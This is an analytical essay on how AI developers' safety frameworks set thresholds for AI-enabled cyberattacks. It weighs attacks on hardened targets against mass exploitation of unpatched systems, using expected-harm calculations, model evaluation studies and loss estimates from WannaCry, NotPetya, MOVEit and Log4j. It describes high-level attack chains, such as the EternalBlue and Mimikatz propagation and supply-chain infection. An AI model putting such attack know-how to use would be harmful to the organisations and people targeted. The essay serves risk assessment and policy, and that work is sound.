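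To find the expensive phases, the researchers then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen attacks. These attacks had done, or could have done, exceptional damage, and included Stuxnet, NotPetya, SolarWinds and the theft of data from Equifax. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and other expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. The researchers priced the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least a tenth of the total cost. Preparing the malware and exploits was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks, at an average cost of about $207,000. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven attacks, at about $45,000, and breaking in was a bottleneck in only four, at about $19,000.

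These figures don't apply directly to mass exploitation. With an n-day, someone has often already published an exploit, so much of the most expensive phase may be free. An attacker also pays for the exploit only once, regardless of the number of victims. How widely an attack spreads depends on the cost of each additional victim, which the survey did not estimate separately. The estimates also come from a small group of people at one company, who had to imagine repeating attacks that others had carried out.

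In the final stage, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved both of the simplest tasks, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of twelve hard ones. It succeeded 40 percent of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection but only about 6 percent of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of a failed plan.

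The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities. This supports counting mass exploitation, but the test scores are weak evidence for it, because success on one challenge doesn't show how many targets a model could attack in a day, or at what price. The researchers propose measuring how well a model can repeat a task across several targets, but they report only success rates on individual challenges. The scores are also very old, and GPT-5.3-Codex later did far better on CVE-Bench, a different test.

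The general argument about cost has lasted. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that lower costs for attackers raise the risk of attacks at greater scale. Less than six months later, their company, Google DeepMind, removed the level that dealt most directly with that risk. The removal is compatible with the argument if Google DeepMind thought that attacks on weak organisations would become cheaper and more common without becoming severe, but it has not published a calculation to show this.

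### Many novices or one powerful attacker

A model can make attacks broader by letting one person attack thousands of organisations, or by letting thousands of people each attack a few more. The Frontier Model Forum lists this difference among its open questions. It contrasts help that lets one actor carry out a large-scale attack with "cumulative" help, where a population of novices together might tip the balance between attackers and defenders.

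Most developers' thresholds concern how much a model improves what an individual can do, and several require the improvement to be "significant" or "material" without giving a number. Developers can measure it with a controlled trial that gives some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Suppose a novice with the model breaks into three small organisations a month, and one without it breaks into two. The developer could fairly call that a modest improvement. But if 20,000 novices used the model this way, they would carry out 20,000 extra break-ins a month. A trial of individuals would miss nearly all of this harm, because it measures skill and not how many people would use the model or what they would want to do with it.

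Multiplying the harm one attacker does by the number of attackers can also exaggerate the total. Novices with the same model will often find the same flaw and attack the same servers, much as several intruders ended up on one server in JPCERT/CC's case. The fifth intruder on a machine does far less additional harm than the first. Extra attackers add the most harm when they find different victims or do something worse to the ones they share.

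The two cases also call for different safeguards. If one customer's agents are attacking thousands of addresses, a developer can look for that pattern and close the account. Twenty thousand novices may each send a few requests that look like a student's homework or an administrator's routine check. A developer would have to refuse such requests from everyone, including defenders, or accept that some misuse will get through.

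The Frontier Model Forum reports a general consensus among developers that fully automating an attack is a critical step that calls for extra safeguards. One reason it gives is that such a system could work continuously and attack many targets at once, whereas a human attacker has limited skill and time. This reason applies to weakly defended targets at least as well as to hardened ones, since there are more of them and each takes less effort to attack. Yet several of these developers add a condition about strong defences or new flaws to their own thresholds.

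### More of the same crime

The main objection to this view is that mass exploitation is ordinary cybercrime, which police, insurers and security companies already deal with. Safety frameworks are for extreme dangers, and a developer that applied one to every tool useful to thieves would have to include search engines.

Supporters can reply that a large enough increase in scale can create a different kind of problem. For example, institutions that cope well with a steady level of crime may fail when much of it arrives in the same week, because victims have to queue for specialists. Small organisations that rely on being too unimportant to attack also lose that protection, all at the same time, once attacking them takes almost no effort.

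Automation made attacks broader before AI, so greater breadth alone doesn't show a change in kind. If a model only lets criminals send more exploit attempts, most of the extra attempts will hit servers that other criminals have already reached, or fail because the exploit doesn't fit the server's configuration. The case for a change in kind is much stronger if the model can do what scripts do badly, such as adapting an exploit to thousands of different servers or taking control of the network behind each one. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework came close to making this distinction by requiring a drastic cut in the cost of the whole attack, including the theft or destruction at the end.

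A second objection is that many models will be able to attack weak targets because doing so requires less skill. If anyone can already download a model that does it, restricting one more achieves little. Under Google DeepMind's current rules, a release counts as adding little risk if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, each can treat its own contribution as negligible while attacks become steadily easier. Google DeepMind recognises a similar difficulty when it says its recommended protections for model weights are effective only if the whole field adopts them.

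## The view that total expected harm should decide

A developer that sees little danger in another release because similar models are already public is making a claim about added harm. Supporters of the third view want developers to estimate that harm and use the estimate to decide whether a capability counts as dangerous. They consider the strength of a target's defences only a rough guide to the damage an attack will do.

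A few companies already define their thresholds partly by harm. Google DeepMind's remaining cyber level refers to additional expected harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the thresholds of eight developers. One of them, G42 of Abu Dhabi, counts automated attacks "against unsecured or secured targets" if they could cause critical damage, so the target's defences don't affect whether an attack counts.

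### An illustrative calculation

Expected harm over a year is the product of four factors:

yearly harm = campaigns × targets reached per campaign × chance of success × mean loss per success

The harm a model adds is the yearly harm with it minus the yearly harm without it. Because the factors multiply, small improvements compound. A model that raised each factor by half would multiply the total by about five, but a test that measured only the chance of success would show only a 50 percent increase.

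Suppose one group of attackers tries to break into a single hardened target once a year, with a 2 percent chance of causing a $5 billion loss. Another group attacks 20,000 weak servers once a year, gets into 2 percent of them, and causes an average loss of $250,000 at each. The first group's expected harm is $100 million a year (2 percent of $5 billion), and so is the second's (400 break-ins at $250,000 each). These numbers are invented, but if they were right, a model that enabled the first attack would be, on this view, as dangerous as one that enabled the second. A threshold based on hardened targets would cover only the first model.

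The two attacks have the same average loss but very different extremes. In most years the first group causes no loss at all. How much the second group's results vary depends on whether its break-ins are correlated, meaning that they tend to succeed or fail together. If the break-ins were independent, the attackers would enter between about 360 and 440 servers in 95 years out of 100, and the loss would hardly vary.

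But mass exploitation relies on one exploit, so it is a poor assumption that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If the exploit fails on common configurations, nearly every attempt fails, which may be why the early attacks on PHP2Shell led to no publicly known break-ins. If it works on most configurations, attackers compromise thousands of servers in the same week. The table compares the hardened target with three versions of the attack on weak servers.

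| Attack | Usual year | Bad year | Average loss | Chance of losing $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hardened target | No loss | $5 billion, 1 year in 50 | $100 million | 2% |
| Weak servers, independent | $90–110 million | Hardly worse | $100 million | Practically zero |
| Weak servers, exploit works on a fifth of them or on none | No loss | $1 billion, 1 year in 10 | $100 million | 10% |
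| Weak servers, exploit works on all of them or on none | No loss | $5 billion, 1 year in 50 | $100 million | 2% |

In the last version, attacking weak servers is exactly as risky as attacking the hardened target. A regulator who cared only about losses of $1 billion or more would worry most about the version in which the exploit works on a fifth of the servers, while a regulator with a $5 billion threshold would ignore that version.

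The number of campaigns matters too. If a model makes attacks on weak servers so easy that there are ten campaigns a year, while the hardened target still faces one attempt, the formula gives $1 billion for the weak servers. That is correct if each campaign finds new victims. But if all ten enter the same 400 poorly maintained servers, the actual harm may be little more than $100 million, because later intruders find less to take or destroy.

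More campaigns also make a bad year more likely. If the ten campaigns attack different servers, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of using an exploit that works on a fifth of the servers, the chance of at least one $1 billion loss in a year is about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single campaign.

### What tests of skill leave out

Developers' tests mostly measure how often a model succeeds at a hacking task, which corresponds to only one of the four factors. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that analysts can therefore infer little about risk from such tests alone. They also have to estimate how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or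 helps them avoid detection.

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows why adoption matters. Phishing reports to the FBI's complaint centre did not increase notably in 2023, even though language models can write persuasive phishing emails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. A separate industry count fell suddenly after March 2023, when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that writing the emails was never what limited attackers, but they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

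They also tested three models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask during a break-in. The questions were neutrally worded, and some appeared to come from a system administrator. The models agreed to help with 90 to 99 percent of the questions and answered 33 to 55 percent correctly.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, though those scores alone might have seemed alarming. The help made known techniques quicker to learn and use, but it did not let attackers reach many more victims, and a complete novice could not have used it to carry out an attack.

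These models are long out of date, and answering questions is much less than running an attack. The same method could give a much worse result for a newer model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that the risk would rise considerably if anyone could download a tool that automated the stages of a ransomware attack after the break-in, because it would save labour and let attackers work on a larger scale. Such a tool could be dangerous even if it never defeated a hardened target.

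Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so testers should measure many abilities as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must concentrate on likely harms. That is a good reason to choose research projects by expected harm, but the objection is harder to dismiss for a threshold, which has to work before the harm occurs. A developer that waited for evidence of adoption would add its safeguards after the attacks had begun.

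### Estimating the harm that AI adds

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate all the factors in expected harm. They multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Murray and several of the others work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

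The researchers began with nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a government that spies on an arms manufacturer. They estimated the yearly loss from each without useful AI, mostly using figures that predate criminals' widespread use of AI. They then divided each attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines, and assumed the attacker must complete every step.

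Under this assumption, small improvements at each step compound. With five steps and an 80 percent chance of completing each, an attack succeeds 33 percent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90 percent, the attack succeeds 59 percent of the time.

The researchers then estimated how much AI would change each factor. They used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real vulnerabilities from schemes that reward people for finding flaws. They told experts the hardest task that a model could solve and asked, for instance, how many more gangs would attempt a given attack with the model's help.

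Nine security specialists made separate estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, then discussed and revised them. Because this took so much time, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, for the other scenarios.

Finally, the researchers put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that influence it. The diagram starts with a model's test results and ends with the yearly loss. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and calculated the loss each time, to show how uncertain the result was.

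With the best models of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They rose further for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both sets. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario.

In the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware against large companies, the best models of the time appeared to reduce the expected loss. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out some of the very large losses and lowered the average. The apparent reduction may therefore come mainly from the estimation method.

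Two pairs of scenarios allow a comparison between weaker and stronger targets. In the first pair, a ransomware gang of about ten people exploits a flaw in a public web application to attack either a company with 75 to 250 employees and basic security or a much larger, better-protected one. As AI improved, more gangs attacked small companies, and successful attacks on them rose sharply. The number of gangs attacking large companies hardly changed, and successful attacks on them rose only modestly.

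In the second pair, attackers with the skills of a capable state sabotage a large and a small electricity company. Better AI drew more additional attackers to the large company, but successful attacks increased more at the small one.

These results support the argument that AI will first increase attacks on weaker targets. They don't establish that most of the added harm will occur there, because a successful attack on a large target can do far more harm. In the ransomware scenarios, the gang hopes for about $100,000 from a small company and $1 million from a large one, so ten small ransoms equal one large one. The companies also differ in both size and security, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

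In the only scenario that both human specialists and simulated experts assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in losses, in some cases more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and see them as a starting point for other experts to correct.

The main weakness of their models when applied to mass exploitation is that each describes an attack on one target. In a real campaign, attackers do some of the work once for thousands of victims. In a scenario involving stolen passwords, the researchers handled this by assuming that the shared preparation always succeeds. With the same assumption for a shared exploit, the calculation would omit the possibility that the exploit works everywhere or nowhere.

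The reported ranges show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year, so they don't give the chance of losing $1 billion in a single year.

The method does have one clear advantage over a capability threshold. It could show how much a safeguard reduces expected harm. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model, but suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting past its safeguards. Suppose a model would add $100 million in expected harm and its safeguards stop three attackers in four. The added harm would then fall to $25 million, provided the attackers who fail don't switch to another model.

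### From an estimate to a threshold

An estimate of harm still needs a limit above which a capability counts as dangerous. Jackson and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describe how to build the estimate and what is wrong with developers' current thresholds, but they do not propose a limit.

Supporters of this view complain that AI companies concentrate on new and spectacular attacks and may overlook gradual changes in common ones, even if those changes shift the balance between attackers and defenders. They also criticise words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which companies rarely define. One exception is Magic, which sets its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity, but OpenAI later removed that figure.

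A yes-or-no threshold also doesn't show how close a model is to the line. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks because a developer can update the probabilities as evidence arrives. In one case in the table, an exploit has a 10 percent chance of working on a fifth of the weak servers, and the expected loss is $100 million. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can adapt exploits to many configurations, and a model that can do this in real attacks would pass 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one that can't. If the model passes, the chance that the exploit works that widely rises from 10 to about 31 percent, and the expected loss rises to about $308 million. A real network would combine many such pieces of evidence.

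Good evidence is scarce, however. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little or no data on some kinds of AI-assisted attack, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to increase sales. Someone also has to update the network as attackers change their methods.

Even with perfect estimates of expected harm, society would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The people who bear the risk, such as the customers of a small shop, did not choose it and have little influence over the companies that create it.

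### How large a catastrophe has to be

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, while its Frontier Governance Framework sets it at $1 billion. OpenAI wrote the second framework to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it also reflects the company's own evolving practices.

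If each break-in caused $250,000 in harm, a campaign would need 4,000 victims to reach $1 billion and 800,000 to reach $200 billion. Mass exploitation could therefore easily count under the framework with the $1 billion threshold but not under the one with the $200 billion threshold.

The kind of attack can matter as much as the amount of harm. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, counting only harm from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A campaign that cost ordinary shops $2 billion would therefore not qualify.

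The $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's governance framework applies to losses from "a single incident". Suppose one operator breaks into 400 organisations through the same flaw. This could count as 400 incidents, one per victim, or as one incident covering the whole campaign. If the average loss is $250,000, the campaign falls below the threshold either way, because the total is only $100 million. If the operator breaks into 5,000 organisations, the total is $1.25 billion, and the campaign counts as a catastrophe only if all the break-ins are treated as one incident.

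Several operators often use the same flaw, as they did with React2Shell. Counting by operator would split their attacks into several incidents, while counting by flaw would combine them into one that might last for months. If thousands of novices each used a model to attack a few organisations through different flaws, no way of counting would treat the attacks as a single large incident, however high the total loss.

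Insurers have long argued about this kind of wording. After the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, the leaseholder and his insurers disputed in court whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, whose policies were not all worded alike.

It makes sense to limit which losses count, because almost any widely used product might eventually reach $1 billion if its developer had to add up every loss its model contributed to over many years. Losses that arrive together are also harder to recover from than the same losses spread over time. But both reasons favour counting a campaign as a whole, since its break-ins share a cause and happen close together.

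OpenAI's wording leaves some room for this view. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm "including" those that reach the stated figures, so a risk may qualify without reaching them. The company says it considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. However, it sorts models into tiers mainly by what they can do, and its description of the cyber category refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which could exclude a large but simple campaign.

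### Guesses, rare disasters and convenient numbers

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the true figure behind an estimate of $100 million could be anywhere from about $1.2 million to $8.1 billion. A developer could hardly justify pausing or releasing a model on that basis.

Supporters can reply that a threshold based on hardened targets also relies on guesses, because whoever chose it had to assume that attacks on weak targets would do less harm. A written estimate at least lets others see the assumption. Some errors also cancel out in comparisons. If the average loss per victim is the same with and without the model, a developer can estimate how many times larger the harm becomes without knowing that loss. Murray and colleagues likewise consider their results more useful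 for comparing risks than for measuring them. Comparisons aren't enough for a limit stated in dollars, which requires an estimate of the loss itself.

Rare disasters pose another difficulty because their probability is hard to estimate. Suppose malware from an attack on weak servers has a small chance each year of spreading out of control and causing $100 billion in damage. A chance of one in 1,000 adds $100 million to the expected yearly harm, as much as all the ordinary break-ins in the example. A chance of one in 10,000 adds only $10 million. No record of past attacks is long enough to show which estimate is right, yet the choice between them could decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

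One answer is to set a separate limit for extreme losses, such as a maximum probability that a model will contribute to a loss above $1 billion. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an average. The probability would still be partly a guess, but people could argue about it directly.

Critics can also object that the result is easy to tune. A company that wants to release a model could reduce each of the four factors by a fifth, which would lower the total by 59 percent. This would be hard to call dishonest because the true values are so uncertain. The company could also choose a convenient baseline. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers who compare each new model only with earlier AI models may gradually come to accept risks they would once have rejected.

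Outsiders could limit the developer's room for favourable assumptions by fixing the baseline and the loss figures in advance, so that the developer supplies only its test results. Some room would remain, because the developer would still have to estimate from those results how likely real attacks are to succeed. But thresholds based on hardened targets also leave room for judgment, as OpenAI and Irregular showed when they reached apparently conflicting conclusions about GPT-6 Astra. If the calculation is published, critics can at least identify a number that seems wrong and work out how much it affects the result.

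## How much harm mass attacks on weak targets have done

Past attacks are the best check on an estimate of expected harm. Four especially useful examples are WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, Log4j in 2021 and MOVEit in 2023. None of them required AI, so they show how much damage attackers can do by exploiting one flaw with ordinary tools.

### WannaCry

WannaCry is the closest match to the question, because it hit systems that were still unpatched about two months after Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. It was both ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment, and a worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. It spread through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for this flaw.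 WannaCry's makers put EternalBlue into their worm, which began to spread on 12 May.

The WannaCry worm reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). Although the attackers had not singled out the NHS, the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff at 34 of those trusts out of their devices. The other 46 had mostly shut down their systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

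Five trusts had to send ambulances to other hospitals. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but they relied on their usual reporting channels, and nobody counted how many patients the five trusts had turned away.

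Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, and the NHS's technology agency had twice told trusts to install it. About 5 percent of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching. Some of it was medical equipment, such as MRI scanners with XP built in, which the trusts couldn't update themselves but could have isolated. The National Audit Office found that better-managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched organisations. The technology agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. England's hospitals were poorly defended in 2017, which weakens the argument that systems whose failure would be catastrophic are well defended.

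The damage could have been much worse. WannaCry contacted a particular web address before locking a machine, and stopped if it got an answer. On the first evening a security researcher registered the address, and the worm stopped locking machines. Of the 34 locked-out trusts, 29 were in two of the NHS's regions, probably because the worm had reached those regions earlier in the day. The timing also helped, because most doctors' practices close at weekends, and by Sunday evening 44 percent of practices had installed the patches they needed.

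Nobody has a reliable figure for the worldwide loss. Cyence, a firm that models risk for insurers, estimated $4 billion, according to The Loop, a political science blog. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* repeats an estimate of about $8 billion. Even the NHS had not worked out what the attack cost it, though the auditors examined its disruption in detail. A $4 billion loss would average about $20,000 per computer, which makes sense only if most of the loss came from interrupted work rather than repairs.

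Those who would count only attacks on hardened targets can point out that the hard part of WannaCry, writing the EternalBlue exploit, took the skill of one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies. Their opponents can reply that WannaCry's makers didn't need that skill, because they could download the exploit. A model that wrote reliable exploits from published patches could give attackers the same advantage without waiting for a leak, even if it couldn't find new flaws.

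### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya against organisations in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had no way to track the keys that unlocked the files, so paying was useless. They wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices.

The attackers broke into the supplier of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to report their taxes, and sent out NotPetya through its updates. Foreign companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries were infected the same way. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, explain that NotPetya then spread inside a network by using EternalBlue to enter unpatched machines and Mimikatz, a tool already circulating among hackers, to take administrators' passwords from those machines' memory. With those passwords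 it could log in to patched machines as well, so a few unpatched computers could let it bring down a network that was otherwise up to date.

NotPetya is weaker evidence than WannaCry about unpatched systems. Missing patches helped it spread, but the attackers also had to take over a software supplier, and they chose Ukraine deliberately. A threshold like Anthropic's, which covers sophisticated destructive attacks, would probably include a model that could carry out such an attack.

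CNN (2018) reported that the White House blamed Russia in February 2018 and spoke of "billions of dollars in damage". The official American estimate is $10 billion, or $11.9 billion in 2023 prices, according to The Loop.

Company accounts provide a partial check. Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve collected the costs that eight listed companies reported. These totaled about $1.8 billion, including $670 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for the delivery company FedEx and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk. Some losses turned out to be larger. Leader's Edge (2020) reported that Verisk, an insurance data company, later put FedEx's cost at about $1 billion, and that Merck filed an insurance claim for $1.3 billion.

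Crosignani and colleagues estimated from the fall in customers' profits that customers of the eight companies lost $7.3 billion, about four times as much as the companies that NotPetya hit directly. Maersk's customers couldn't move their goods, and Merck couldn't supply vaccines to the American public health agency. The combined losses come to $9.1 billion, close to the official estimate, although this total leaves out Ukrainian companies, hospitals, governments and every company without public accounts.

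This figure is less certain than it looks. The first version of the study put the customers' loss at $15 billion, as Roland reported in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (2020), and the researchers halved that estimate within a year. The peer-reviewed version, *Pirates without borders* (2023) by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, still reports that the losses quadrupled.

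The security company ESET said that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). ESET was more likely describing where the infected machines were than where the money was lost. If 80 percent of the financial loss was in Ukraine, and the $9.1 billion fell mostly elsewhere, the worldwide loss would have been about $45 billion, more than four times the official estimate.

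Several things kept the losses down. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its staff handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected to one another. Customers of the companies hit drew on their cash and bank credit, which let them maintain investment and employment. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on those customers' own customers, so the losses seem to have stopped one step down the supply chain.

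### MOVEit

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer to exchange large or confidential files. A flaw in its web pages let outsiders send commands to its database, and Cl0p, a criminal group, began using the flaw on 27 May 2023. *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the group installed a hidden page on each server it broke into, through which it could send commands and copy files.

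The manufacturer, Progress Software, released a patch on 31 May, at least four days after the thefts began, so no customer could have installed it in time to stop the first ones. *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, an analysis by the security company Emsisoft, suggests that Cl0p had switched from locking files to stealing them so that it could steal from as many organisations as possible before a patch appeared. The group had already attacked three other file-transfer products. In early 2023 it claimed to have stolen data from about 130 organisations in ten days through one of them, GoAnywhere.

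The MOVEit attacks show how much harm an attacker can do by hitting many targets, but the servers weren't weak targets, because the flaw Cl0p used was not yet known. Amazon's threshold for new vulnerabilities would probably cover a model that could do what Cl0p did. OpenAI's Critical level might not, because it would apply only if MOVEit counted as a hardened system. For a model that can use only known flaws, the attacks are relevant mainly because they show what happens once someone has a working exploit for a widely used product.

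Cl0p stole files from hundreds of MOVEit installations. By June 2024 Emsisoft had counted 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million affected people, with some people counted more than once. The organisations outnumber the installations because many had entrusted their data to a company that used MOVEit, or to one whose contractor did. Cybersecurity Dive found that about 84 percent of known victims were affected through a supplier. For example, SecurityWeek reported that Cl0p obtained data from the BBC and British Airways by stealing files from their payroll provider, the British company Zellis. The tally is an estimate because it relies partly on claims Cl0p made on its website, TechTarget notes.

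Estimates of the financial loss differ by a factor of almost 16. Emsisoft multiplied the number of people affected by $165, IBM's figure for the average cost of one stolen record, and got $15.8 billion. It presented this as an illustration and said an accurate calculation was impossible. According to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, insurance executives said privately that $1 billion was more realistic.

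Outsiders can't check the executives' figure, but it is easier to believe than the one from the $165-per-record method. That method implies that Nuance, a software company with 1.2 million affected people, lost about $200 million. This is more than twice what NotPetya cost Nuance when it shut down the company's services, and Nuance announced no such loss. The method goes wrong because it assumes every record costs the same, but a company that loses a million records doesn't need a thousand times as many lawyers and investigators as one that loses a thousand.

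The lower figure may still leave out harm to the people whose records Cl0p stole. Criminals can use such records for fraud years later, and hardly any of those losses will appear in the accounts of the company that lost the data.

### Log4j

Log4j is a free library that programs use to record what they are doing. In versions released since 2013, specially written text could make Log4j fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker only had to get a program to record the text. Thousands of software packages contained Log4j, and many of their users didn't know it.

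An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and the developers released a fix the next day. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found no sign that attackers had used the flaw before 9 December. A company had seen some activity on 1 December, but it looked like a test of the engineer's own code. The flaw was an n-day except during the day between its disclosure and the fix.

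One company saw scanning for the flaw increase within two hours of publication. Five days after disclosure, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. Attackers used the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, added an exploit for it to botnets, and used it in several ransomware attacks between January and March 2022. Government spies also used it.

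Yet by July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using the flaw. The Board was also somewhat surprised that attackers had exploited it less than many experts had predicted.

Poor records may explain some of the gap between the harm people feared and the harm recorded. Many organisations didn't record whether an intruder had used Log4j, few had to report it, and nobody collected the reports that existed. The number of attempts was a poor measure of criminal activity, because security researchers were scanning too and defenders often couldn't tell them from criminals. Another company, Akamai, attributed about 57 percent of the activity it saw in the first week to known malicious actors.

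Defenders also made an unusually large effort, with thousands of security staff working through weekends and the December holidays. Those who couldn't upgrade at once deleted the faulty part of the library, filtered suspicious traffic or disconnected machines. The American government gave its civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw.

Another reason is probably that Log4j was part of so many different programs. An attacker had to know where each program logged text from outside and what they could reach from there. In January 2022 attackers concentrated on VMware Horizon, a remote desktop product, where one method worked on many servers. If this is right, Log4j was hard to exploit on a mass scale for much the same reason as PHP2Shell.

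The response was costly even where nobody broke in. One American government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which comes to $3.3 million at an assumed $100 an hour. If about 300 organisations each spent that much, the total would be $1 billion. The flaw affected almost every organisation with a network, so the actual total may well have been higher, but nobody has added it up. It is also unclear whether such costs belong in an estimate of harm from break-ins, because defenders have to check their systems whether or not anyone attacks.

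The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. In November 2022, four months after the board's review, American officials disclosed that hackers backed by the Iranian government had used the flaw to enter a federal agency through an unpatched VMware Horizon server. The hackers reached the machine that controlled the agency's Windows network. The compromise was deep, but it affected one organisation.

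### The losses set against definitions of catastrophe

One of OpenAI's two frameworks sets the threshold for harm at $1 billion and the other at hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Model Forum sets it at tens of billions.

| Episode | Patch before the attacks? | Estimated loss | $1 billion | Tens of billions | Hundreds of billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Yes, for about two months | $4 billion (model) to $8 billion | Passes | Falls short | Falls short |
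| NotPetya | Yes, but patched machines fell too | $10 billion (US government) | Passes | Borderline | Falls short |
| MOVEit | No | $1 billion (insurers, in private) to $15.8 billion (illustration) | Borderline or passes | Only on the illustration | Falls short |
| Log4j | One day late | No total | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it |

Every estimate of the damage from WannaCry or NotPetya exceeds $1 billion. WannaCry alone shows that attacks on unpatched systems can cause a billion dollars in harm. Since one worm did all of its damage, the dispute over what counts as a single incident doesn't apply.

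No attack in the table caused close to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya would have had to do 20 times as much damage to reach $200 billion, and WannaCry 50 times as much. If WannaCry's losses had grown in proportion to the number of infected computers, it would have had to infect about ten million computers to reach that total.

Longer-term data support the same conclusion. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) estimates the losses from 24 major cyber events since 1998. The Loop puts the total from 1998 to 2024 at $326.4 billion, adjusted for inflation, and Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts it at about $350 billion. By comparison, natural disasters cost $635.8 billion in 2024 alone. Losses from cyber events were highest in 2003, the only year they reached about $100 billion. Two of the worms that spread that year, Slammer and Blaster,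 used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, though others arrived as email attachments.

At least one event in this record cost more than NotPetya, which caused $11.9 billion in losses. An earlier count in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* lists 21 events with losses of up to $310.4 billion, or almost $15 billion each on average. Recent events have cost less. According to War on the Rocks, MOVEit and three others (two attacks on American companies and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike) cost $8–10 billion in total.

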